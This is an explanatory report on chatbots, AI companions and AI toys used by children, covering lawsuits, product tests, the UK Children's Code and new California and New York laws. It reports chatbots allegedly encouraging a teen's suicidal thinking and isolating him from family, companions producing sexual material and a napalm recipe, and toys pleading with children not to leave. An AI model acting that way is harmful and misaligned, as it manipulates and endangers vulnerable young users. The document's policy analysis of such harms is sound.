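Two American lawsuits are the main reason chatbots' influence on teenagers became a political issue. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to a companion on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had released a dangerous product to children without proper safeguards, and that its chatbots had drawn her son into an intimate and sexualised relationship.

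Character.AI argued in court that the right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors, in November 2025 according to Robb's slides on *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*.

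Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had at first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had become his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to TechCrunch's *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*, the company argues that Raine got around ChatGPT's safety features and so broke its terms of service. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help. The case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025.

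Both complaints present one side's version of events, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. But even if OpenAI is right that Adam got around the safety features, the Raine case shows a serious failure, because a distressed 16-year-old was able to do so. Both cases also involve months of conversation with a single chatbot, which no experiment on minors has tested.

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicides. McBain and colleagues estimate that 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Some people in a group that large, and unhappier than average, would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots may also have persuaded other teenagers to seek help, but lawsuits wouldn't record those cases. Estimating a rate would require comparing similar teenagers who did and did not confide in a chatbot.

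The cases also do not show that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults. Robb and Mann list, alongside Setzer, a 17-year-old who became isolated and had violent outbursts after using AI companions, and a 19-year-old whose companion encouraged him to kill Queen Elizabeth. People hear about such cases because a family sued or the police made an arrest, so the ages of those involved are weak evidence of who is most at risk. Parents may also be more likely to sue over the death of a child than the death of an adult son or daughter, whose messages they may never see.

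### Tests of companions, and what young users report

Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and judged all three an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. According to Robb and Mann, the companions readily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and advice that could be deadly if followed. One gave a recipe for napalm. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) adds that the sexual material included explicit role-play.

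Robb and Mann report no failure rate for these tests. Like the tests of AI toys, their tests show which responses a product can produce, but not how often it produces them. But teenagers are more likely than six-year-olds to raise the subjects testers try, so these tests are probably closer to real use than the toy tests.

Young users' own reports give a rough idea of how often they have bad experiences with companions and chatbots. In the 2025 survey, 34% of companion users said a companion had ever made them uncomfortable, and 6% said it happened frequently. In the 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, including 16% of 9- to 12-year-olds, 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 21% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a third of those affected had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

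These figures count users rather than replies, and they leave out some of the most important replies. A teenager notices when a chatbot says something crude, but she is much less likely to object when it agrees that her friends are against her, and she might even find that reply helpful.

Children's answers also give some evidence on whether chatbots tell troubled users where to find human help, a safeguard that testers look for. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had given them information about mental health support. The share was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. Many of these children had ordinary problems and did not need a referral, so neither figure shows how often chatbots referred children who needed help. The survey did not ask whether any of them contacted the services.

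## Age-appropriate design codes

Age-appropriate design codes are sets of legal standards for how companies build online services that children are likely to use. By contrast, rules that rely on someone objecting to a particular message would miss a chatbot that flatters a teenager or a toy that looks sad when a child leaves.

The first of these codes was the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it to "protect children within the digital world, not protect them from it" (ICO, *Children's code evaluation*, 2023).

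### How the UK code works

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code covers online services that people under 18 in the UK are likely to use, even if the company did not design them for children. It can therefore apply to general-purpose chatbots and internet-connected toys. Most of its 15 standards concern how a service collects and uses children's personal data, rather than the content of individual videos or replies.

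*Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, an official guide for businesses, explains that the code applies existing data protection law to children's services and is not a separate law. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it uses data fairly and lawfully. The ICO can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, for using data unlawfully.

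Before launching a service, a company must complete a data protection impact assessment, in which it describes the data it will use, identifies the risks to children and decides how to reduce them. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* standard lists risks to consider, including peer pressure, misinformation, excessive risk-taking, compulsive use and the undermining of parental authority. An unlikely harm can still count as a high risk if it would be serious. A company that leaves a high risk in place has to consult the ICO before going ahead.

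The ICO also expects most larger companies to consult children and parents, for example through user testing. But a small toy company can skip this step if it records a good reason.

The ICO's *Best interests of the child* standard requires companies to make those interests a primary consideration, a phrase from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. These interests include the child's need to develop her own views and identity. Companies may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks their commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

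The standard most relevant to AI companions is the ICO's *Detrimental use of data*, which bars companies from using children's data in ways that harm children's wellbeing or contradict official advice. It covers features that keep children online, for which the UK's Chief Medical Officers have recommended a precautionary approach while research continues. The ICO therefore considers that a company probably breaks the law if it uses children's data to make a service hard to leave. Under the standard, companies should present the choice to continue in neutral terms, without suggesting that a child will lose out by stopping.

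Default settings matter because many children never change them. The ICO's *Default settings* standard requires high privacy by default, with optional personalisation off until the child turns it on. This could apply to an AI companion's memory of earlier conversations. A company might claim that it is exempt from offering a setting because remembering the user is core to its product, but the ICO says it will look "very carefully" at such claims.

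A nudge is a design feature that steers people towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button next to a small "no". The ICO's *Nudge techniques* standard forbids nudges only when they lead children to give unnecessary data, weaken their privacy or lie about their age. The ICO's consultation draft (2019) also covered nudges to keep using a service. The final code covers those under its standard on detrimental use, which applies only when a company uses personal data.

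### What the code assumes about age

The ICO's *Age appropriate application* standard divides childhood into five bands. A company can establish its users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risks, or give all users the same protections. The first option requires age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.

The bands matter most where a service has to explain something. The table combines the ICO's recommendations on nudges with those in its *Parental controls* standard.

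| Age band | How to handle a change to privacy settings | How to explain monitoring by a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5, "pre-literate and early literacy" | Give rules without explanations and steer the child towards high privacy or an adult | Audio or video for the child |
| 6–9, "core primary school years" | Give rules with simple explanations and steer the child in the same way | The same, plus help for parents in discussing privacy |
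| 10–12, "transition years" | Explain the risks, encourage a conscious decision and suggest involving an adult | The same, plus material the child can use alone |
| 13–15, "early teens" | Explain the risks, encourage a conscious decision and point to sources of support | Explain the balance between the parent's and the child's privacy rights |
| 16–17, "approaching adulthood" | As for 13–15, but without extra barriers | A clear sign when monitoring is active |

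These recommendations assume that young children need rules and adult help, that children from about the age of ten can weigh a choice if someone explains it, and that understanding makes teenagers better at deciding for themselves. The ICO accepts that age is an imperfect guide to any one child, and lets companies use different age bands if they can justify them.

Other protections do not change with age. The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* explains that for privacy defaults, profiling, data sharing and location, a company only needs to know whether someone is under 18. The standard on detrimental use does not specify an age at which children can cope with features that exploit peer pressure or the pursuit of rewards. The code therefore reflects an assumption that children get steadily better at understanding a choice but need protection from pressure until they turn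 18.

The ICO's age bands describe how well children understand privacy. The ICO did not design them to predict whether a child will believe a machine or follow its instructions, and a child's understanding of privacy could develop separately from their ability to resist a machine's influence.

### An AI toy that pleads

An AI toy might look sad and beg a six-year-old to stay when she says she is going to play with her friends. Miko 3 did something close to this with PIRG's testers.

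The ICO's age-appropriate design code applies to a toy that sends a child's speech to the company's servers. The first example in the code's *Connected toys and devices* standard is a talking teddy bear that does this. A toy maker that buys its language model from another company still has its duties under the code. But the code would not cover a toy that worked entirely offline and stored its data only on the device, even if it used the same words to pressure a child.

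The standard on detrimental use is the most relevant to a toy that pleads with a child not to leave, since it says a child should be able to stop "without feeling pressurised or disadvantaged". However, the standard covers uses of personal data, and the ICO accepts that some features for holding attention use none. A toy that says "but you told me you were lonely yesterday" is clearly using what it has recorded about the child. If it plays the same plea whenever anyone says goodbye, the company could argue that the plea does not depend on the child's data. The ICO could answer that the toy had to process the child's voice to detect the goodbye. Either plea might keep the child from leaving, but the code does not settle whether the standard covers the second.

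The standard on nudges barely applies. A lawyer might call the toy's plea to keep talking a nudge to provide unnecessary data, since a longer conversation gives the company more recordings, but that stretches the wording. The ICO also recommends nudging six- to nine-year-olds towards taking breaks, the opposite of what this toy does, but a company can ignore that recommendation without breaking the standard.

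The rule on defaults could make the toy's plea less personal by limiting what the toy remembers, and it might weaken a companion's advice for the same reason. It would not stop a child from growing fond of the toy, or stop the toy from agreeing with everything the child says.

The company should also have considered the plea before it sold the toy, because the ICO lists compulsive use and loss of autonomy as risks. Toy makers can follow the ICO's *Sample data protection impact assessment*, which the regulator produced with a connected toy manufacturer. The code is clearer about microphones than about persuasion. A toy needs an obvious sign that it is listening for its name, must not collect personal data while it waits, and should let the family switch the connection off. The ICO would therefore find it easier to assess PIRG's finding that Curio's Grok listened to nearby conversations whenever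 it was on than to assess Miko's sad face.

Suppose the toy answers a question about jumping off furniture by suggesting somewhere higher. The danger comes from the advice, which might use no information about the child beyond the question. Data protection law governs what companies do with people's data, and the ICO states that it "does not regulate content".

The impact assessment can address bad advice indirectly. A company must consider whether its use of data could "cause, permit or contribute to" physical harm, misinformation or risk-taking. Since the toy cannot reply without processing the child's speech, a broad reading of this requirement would cover every reply. But the company's duty is to assess and reduce the risk, and the code has no test of whether an answer is true. An ICO inspector would therefore have little reason to object if a toy misidentified the most abundant elements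 in the galaxy.

### The 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave part of the code's approach a firmer legal basis. Section 81, a data protection provision, requires companies designing an online service to consider how best to protect and support children. Companies must also take into account that children may be less aware of the risks and "have different needs at different ages and at different stages of development". The duty took effect on 5 February 2026.

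The duty probably changes little for companies that already follow the code. According to the ICO's *Data protection by design and by default*, the duty covers the same services as the code, and a company that conforms to the code is likely to comply. The Act exempts "preventive or counselling services" from this duty. The maker of a mental health chatbot might claim that exemption, but the maker of a companion sold for entertainment would have a much weaker case.

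The ICO's updated guidance from May 2026, *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?*, still describes nudge techniques narrowly, as ways of getting children to hand over too much data. It also mentions companies' separate duties under the Online Safety Act, which covers harmful content. The duties it lists fall on "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what others post, so they do not clearly apply to a toy that talks only to its owner.

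### Whether the code has changed products

*Five years of the Children's Code*, published by the charity 5Rights Foundation in September 2026, credits the code with making children's accounts private by default, switching off notifications overnight and reducing data collection and profiling. 5Rights campaigns for the code, so it has an interest in calling it a success. But these are visible changes to products, and a regulator that can impose large fines plausibly helped to bring them about.

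It is harder to tell how much of the change the code caused, because companies were also under pressure from parents and other governments. Companies have since announced similar protections in the United States, perhaps because of the code, so the American versions of their apps are no longer a good comparison group for the British ones.

5Rights also describes research by Steve Wood for the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics. Wood found that regulation was affecting how platforms protected children, but that some companies were moving from built-in protections to tools that children or parents have to switch on. If the ICO is right that many children never change their settings, those tools will reach far fewer children than built-in protections would.

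Enforcement has been slow, but some companies have been fined. The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024) described platforms that had taken steps to comply but could do more. Mondaq's *The ICO rates the top ten most popular mobile games* mentions two fines in February 2026 for children's privacy failures, one of £14.47 million for Reddit and one for the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur. 5Rights argues that the ICO must also state what companies have to change and check that they do it, and wants Parliament to write the code itself into law.

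None of these examples involves an AI toy or companion. Switching off notifications overnight comes closest, because it removes prompts that draw children back to a service. The examples are good evidence that a code can change a product's settings, but they do not show that children became harder to influence or that a code would stop a chatbot from flattering them.

### California's code in court

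California modeled its 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act on the UK code. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued, and courts have blocked much of the Act ever since. The dispute is mainly about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts laws that regulate speech based on its content.

The impact assessment was the first major part to fail on appeal. California wanted companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court held that this duty was probably unconstitutional. NetChoice welcomed the ruling, saying the duty compelled companies to speak and turned them into "roving censors". The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, which defends free speech and privacy, praised the court in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision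 to Block Content-Based Provisions*, both for blocking the rules about content and for making clear that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

The UK code can address bad advice mainly through the impact assessment. The American ruling suggests that a state will struggle to use the same method, at least if it asks companies to judge which material is harmful.

A lower court then blocked the Act again in March 2025, and California appealed. On 12 March 2026, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026) upheld part of that order and lifted the rest. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit partly blocks California child online safety law* (2026) reports that the three judges were unanimous. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that NetChoice had not shown that the Act's definition of covered services or its rule on estimating users' ages should be struck down entirely.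 A company could still challenge how the state applied those rules to it. However, the judges found that the restrictions on using children's data and the ban on "dark patterns" (manipulative design) were probably too vague to enforce.

Both sides claimed victory. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called the ruling "a huge win", while NetChoice counted five of the six provisions it had challenged as still blocked. Both accounts can be accurate if the ruling also unblocked provisions that NetChoice had not singled out. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it revived the rules on age estimation and protective privacy defaults. NetChoice won the more important part for children talking to persuasive machines, because the blocked provisions are the most relevant to toys that plead with children.

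The case went back to the lower court. Holland &amp; Knight warned that the Act might stay unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case. In late 2026 it was still unclear when companies would have to comply with the revived parts.

### The argument over newer codes

Supporters think legislators can fix the vague wording. EPIC argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could delete that wording and keep the limits on data use and manipulation. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, also sees the ruling as a guide for legislators. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California.

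Holland & Knight points out that the terms the court criticised appear in other states' codes. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that the recent codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid them, but it does not defend every state's wording. Maryland also has a code. 5Rights says the British code has had influence in Brazil, Ireland and Australia.

The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Researchers do not yet know which chatbot features harm children, so a company told only to avoid harming children's wellbeing would have to guess, and might remove useful material to be safe. A ban on a named feature, such as midnight notifications, is much clearer, but it also encourages companies to invent features the law does not mention.

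Design is harder to regulate separately from content in chatbots, a problem that social networks mostly avoid. A legislator can restrict autoplay without restricting any video, but a chatbot message urging a child to stay is both a design feature and content. Supporters of banning such messages would say that the company chose to build a product that produces them, while opponents would say that the state was deciding what the product may say. The settlement in the Setzer case left that question open. On the ACLU's reading of the 2024 ruling, rules about memory or default settings should be easier to defend in court than rules about what a chatbot tells a child.

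Courts have not always sided with NetChoice. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026) reports that the association lost in October, though the Georgia law restricts access to social media and is not a design code.

In late November 2026, NetChoice sued over Vermont's age-appropriate design code, which imposes a duty of care based on how design and data use affect minors. NetChoice argues that the law requires "proportionate" age assurance without clearly defining it or giving companies a method they can safely rely on (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). It also says that websites would have to collect sensitive information from all their users to identify minors.

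The ICO acknowledges that age assurance can lead to intrusive data collection, though it thinks careful design can prevent this. The British code lets companies avoid the problem by applying its protections to every user instead of checking ages. Vermont's code is due to take effect at the start of 2027 unless a court blocks it first.

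## Laws on companion chatbots and AI toys

The UK's Children's Code regulates what companies do with data, so it does not settle whether a toy may plead with a child to stay. California and New York have since passed laws about how chatbots talk to children. Some require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. Others restrict chatbots' content or design, limit children's access to them, or ban toys that contain them.

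| Law | Main effect | Whom it protects | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Reminders and a suicide protocol | All users, with extra rules for under-18s | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Design rules, time limits and risk assessments | Under-18s | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
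| California SB 867 | Ban on toys with companion chatbots | Under-16s | 1 January 2027, until 2031 | As for SB 243 |
| New York S9051B | Design rules and age checks | Under-18s | 1 January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| New York S9408A | Ban on toys with AI companions | Children aged 12 and under | 22 February 2027, for five years | Up to $15,000 a day per violation |

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

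California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and can meet people's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by sustaining a relationship across conversations. California's later laws use the same definition.

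Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

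The rules for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks users' ages may have to apply them to very few users. New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids this problem by requiring the three-hour reminder for everyone (WSHU, 2025).

A three-hour interval is also long enough that a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would never see the reminder.

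California has already voted to replace its reminder. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, deletes SB 243's special rules for minors and instead requires periodic notices during long conversations, without fixing an interval. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no date of its own, so it should take effect six months earlier, on 1 January, when most new California laws do. Unless another law fills the gap, minors in California will have fewer legal protections during those six months than they had in 2026, though the suicide protocol and the notice for users who might be misled will remain.

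### What a chatbot may not say to a child

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, apparently after Adam Raine, requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards users under 18. Some concern obviously dangerous or sexual content, such as encouraging self-harm. Others concern the relationship. A companion chatbot should not:

- discourage a child from taking breaks, or suggest that she needs to return often
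- claim to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claim to understand her because of a special relationship
- encourage her to rely on it for emotional support
- use praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- encourage her to hide her use of it or get around parental controls.

These rules address much of what product testers found in AI toys. Miko 3 told a tester that it would feel "very sad" if the tester left, and Bondu insisted that it was "real as your friend". Unlike the British code, California's rules apply to such remarks even if the toy used no personal data. They probably also apply to toys that families already own, if the chatbot inside meets the definition and the company still runs it.

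The 14 prohibitions do not mention dangerous play, so it is less clear whether they cover advice about jumping off furniture. However, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must also assess the risk that it will cause "reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm" or severe psychological harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. None of these rules would cover an ordinary wrong answer, such as Bondu's about the elements in the galaxy.

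New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes a similar approach. It prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that chatbots may not feign human feelings, present themselves as a child's friend, romantic partner or professional adviser, or ask unprompted emotional questions. The law firm Fox Rothschild also lists flattery, sycophancy and anything framed as the chatbot's personal opinion among the banned features. The state's attorney general can seek fines and the destruction of unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it.

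Both laws would probably rule out parts of the friend-like chatbot that most young adolescents preferred in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment, such as the phrase "I care". So the laws may make chatbots less appealing to the teenagers they protect. The laws' sponsors might well count that as a success, since they worry about that appeal. But a teenager who finds a regulated chatbot cold could look for an unregulated one.

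### Time limits, memory and age checks

By default, SB 1119 also limits children to one hour per session with a companion chatbot and two hours a day on one company's chatbots. Push notifications are turned off, as is "persistent conversational memory," the law's term for using earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's.

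The memory rule most directly addresses concerns about long relationships, because a chatbot that does not retain past conversations cannot use them to tailor its advice. The rule is looser for teenagers aged 16 and over. A company may turn memory on by default for them if it has effective controls to stop its safeguards from weakening. It may also let them reopen past conversations, provided it does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

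The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's companion and then two with another's. A 17-year-old whose parents ignore the settings also faces a stricter limit than a 10-year-old whose parents relax them. Teenagers without a linked parent have the strongest reason to claim to be adults.

California expects companies to get a user's age bracket mainly from the phone's operating system or app store. A company can avoid determining ages by giving every user the children's protections. In New York, companies must check ages and offer at least one method that does not depend solely on a government ID. They must also delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Users whose age a company has not checked get the version for minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans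 Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), so adults who want the full chatbot will have to prove their age.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

In 2025, California came close to a much stricter limit on access with AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. Newsom vetoed the bill hours after signing SB 243, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

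No company can guarantee that a language model will never do any of these things. In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reproduces, Newsom called the harms "abhorrent" but said that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. He argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and judge what it tells them, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping them away from it. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

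Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Child safety advocates and other groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped it. SB 1119 built on the proposal, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

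The main change from AB 1064 is that SB 1119 only requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful chatbot behaviour. AB 1064 would have required them to more or less guarantee that the behaviour could not happen. A company can meet SB 1119's standard and keep teenage users, which answers Newsom's objection. But a chatbot can still say something dangerous to a child even if its maker has obeyed the law.

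Large companies must have an independent audit by January 2029 or before they first release a companion chatbot, whichever is later, and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that may cover most makers of AI toys and small companion apps. The June version of the bill required annual audits and a process for researchers to obtain anonymised audit data. The final version dropped both, but it requires companies to publish a summary of each audit.

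### The bans on toys

California and New York decided to act before AI toys became safer. SB 867, which Newsom also signed on 10 September 2026, bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as any physical product that a company has "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for under-16s to play with. The law bans possession only with intent to sell, so families may keep the toys they have. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

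New York's ban is slightly later and covers a narrower age range, applying to toys for children aged 12 and under. Hochul signed S9408A on 24 November 2026, and Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, notes that its 90-day delay made it too late for the Christmas season. Hughes says the ban ends in 2031, but the text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets its expiry five years after it takes effect, which means February 2032.

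The two bans also differ in who can enforce them. Like SB 243, California's SB 867 lets a person injured by a violation sue for damages. It creates no new fine for the state to impose, though prosecutors may be able to use California's general law on unfair business practices. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day without proving that a toy injured anyone.

New York's ban applies to anyone who makes, distributes or sells a chatbot toy, but its enforcement clause lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". A shop could argue that it can't be sued because it sells the toy but does not provide the chatbot. The attorney general could reply that the shop provides the chatbot when it hands over the toy. The first version of the bill would have avoided this dispute by letting the attorney general sue anyone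 who broke the ban.

That first version, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2026, would also have required four state officials to report within four years on the toys' risks and benefits, including emotional attachment, educational value, differences between stages of development and whether parents use the controls. The final text omits this study and does not create a task force, although the Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) still described one that would study the risks during the ban.

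California's ban does not require any research either. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it, said that it "hits the pause button" while legislators work out the right protections, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. Both states could reach the end of their bans knowing little more than they do now about how the toys affect children, unless somebody else pays for the research.

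### Four products under California's definitions

A doll that plays a few recorded phrases when a child squeezes its hand is outside all three California laws, because its responses are not adaptive and it may not count as AI. Hello Barbie, which chose among prewritten lines, is a harder case, because California's definition does not require a chatbot to compose its own sentences. If such a doll could keep up a relationship from one day to the next, a court might consider it a companion chatbot.

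The definition excludes a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, such as one that plays songs and sets timers, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that remembers a child's troubles and asks about them the next day would lose this exemption. SB 1119 would then probably apply to it, but shops could still sell it because a speaker made for the whole family is not a toy. The ban would apply if the company put the speaker inside a plush panda and advertised it to young children.

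The ban was written for products like the AI teddy bear. A bear that chats freely, calls itself the child's best friend and remembers her meets the definitions of both a companion chatbot and a toy. Labeling it for ages 16 to 18, as some Amazon listings do, should not exempt it. A product counts as a toy if it is designed, marketed or manufactured for younger children, and a talking bunny promoted for three-year-olds clearly meets that test.

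The maker of a toy with a poor memory has a better argument. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing in PIRG's tests, so its maker could say that the robot is unable to sustain a relationship. A court might answer that the robot's friendly talk meets a child's social needs even within one session, and that the word "including" makes sustaining a relationship an example rather than a requirement. If the maker won, neither the ban nor SB 1119 would cover the toy.

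New York's ban has the same problem, as it borrows its definition of an AI companion from the state's 2025 law. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* says that definition covers only systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unsolicited emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A toy that never asked a child how she felt might fall outside the definition, but it would still have to comply with S9051B, which covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" by text or voice.

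Whether California's SB 243 covers a homework chatbot depends on what else the chatbot can do. The law's definition excludes a bot used only for purposes such as technical assistance or "productivity and analysis related to source information", which could describe a tutor that answers questions about one textbook. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is different because the definition concerns what a system is capable of, and a pupil who opens ChatGPT for algebra can stay to talk about her parents' divorce. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that SB 243 could reach chatbots with a mainly business purpose if people could also use them socially.

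If covered, the chatbot could still help with homework, but it would have to end the session after an hour, even if the pupil was halfway through an essay, unless a parent had changed the settings. SB 1119 exempts chatbots that colleges provide only for use in educational settings, but it has no matching exemption for high schools.

### Breadth, lost learning and free speech

Businesses' most common objection has been that the definitions are too broad. An industry coalition told California's legislators that AB 1064 would cover general-purpose AI, and that a company could not tell in advance which answers it would be penalized for. For example, tips on healthy eating might help most teenagers but reinforce an eating disorder in one who had never mentioned it. The coalition also thought that a chatbot should sometimes take a child's beliefs into account, such as when a seven-year-old asks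 about Santa.

Supporters replied that the breadth was deliberate. Common Sense Media and its allies argued that companion-like features regularly appear in chatbots whose makers never intended them to meet social needs. They said these features make young users more likely to grow attached or to treat the answers as authoritative personal guidance. Adam Raine's case supports their argument, since he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered his case.

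The coalition's examples are better objections to AB 1064's near-guarantee than to its definition. SB 1119 keeps a wide definition but requires reasonable measures, so a company could comply and still let its chatbot be tactful about Santa. By April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce was calling the new bill "an important step in the right direction" (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026), though it still opposed the bill without amendments. Other business groups complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243 and would cost startups too much. The final text removed the overlapping rules and gave smaller companies relief from audits.

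New York kept the wider definition. Its law lets a company keep its young users if it removes the prohibited features. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes a May 2026 memo in which the Business Council overstated what the law requires, saying the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. But a company that risks $25,000 each time its chatbot flatters a child may still exclude minors, as the council predicted. The law exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics.

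Newsom's argument about learning applies better to chatbots than to toys, because teenagers will probably need to use chatbots at work, while no one needs to practice using an AI toy. But banning the toys also gives up any benefit they might have for shy children's speech, which most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought could be worthwhile. The sponsors answer that companies have not shown the toys to be safe, and that the bans are temporary. Ted Lempert, the president of Children Now, which sponsored California's ban, said the ban gives the state time to get safety standards right before the toys reach children.

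That is a fair reason to pause sales of a product that has discussed sex with testers, but a weaker reason to treat all the toys alike. PIRG found in its second round of tests that Kumma had improved since the first and Alilo's bunny had not. Under a ban, Kumma's maker gains nothing from the improvement. A rule that allowed the sale of toys that pass independent tests would reward it, but the states would first have to agree on the tests.

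The bans also depend on whether the chatbot is inside a toy. From January 2027, shops in California may not sell a six-year-old's parents a toy bear with a companion chatbot inside. The child could still talk to a very similar chatbot on a tablet if the chatbot's maker allows young children, and from July she would have SB 1119's protections. A company might try selling an ordinary bear and offering the chatbot as a separate app.

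Free-speech challenges are likely because the laws restrict what chatbots say. SB 1119's risk assessment resembles the one in California's design code that the Ninth Circuit found probably unconstitutional in 2024. But SB 1119's assessment covers defined harms from using a chatbot rather than exposure to harmful material, so the state has a stronger, though still uncertain, case. The term "disproportionate" praise could be challenged as vague, an argument that succeeded against parts of the design code in 2026.

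Supporters of AB 1064 called the harm to children "the direct result of design choices by companies" that imitate intimacy, and did not see chatbots' replies as ordinary speech. Their argument is strongest for memory, time limits and notifications, and weaker for a reply that the company neither wrote nor foresaw. If courts strike down SB 1119's rules on content, its other rules could survive because the law says its provisions are severable.

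### Federal action in the United States

Congress has left most regulation of companion chatbots and AI toys to the states. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* also mentions a federal bill on AI toys and a failed Maryland bill. Levy (2026) wrote in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

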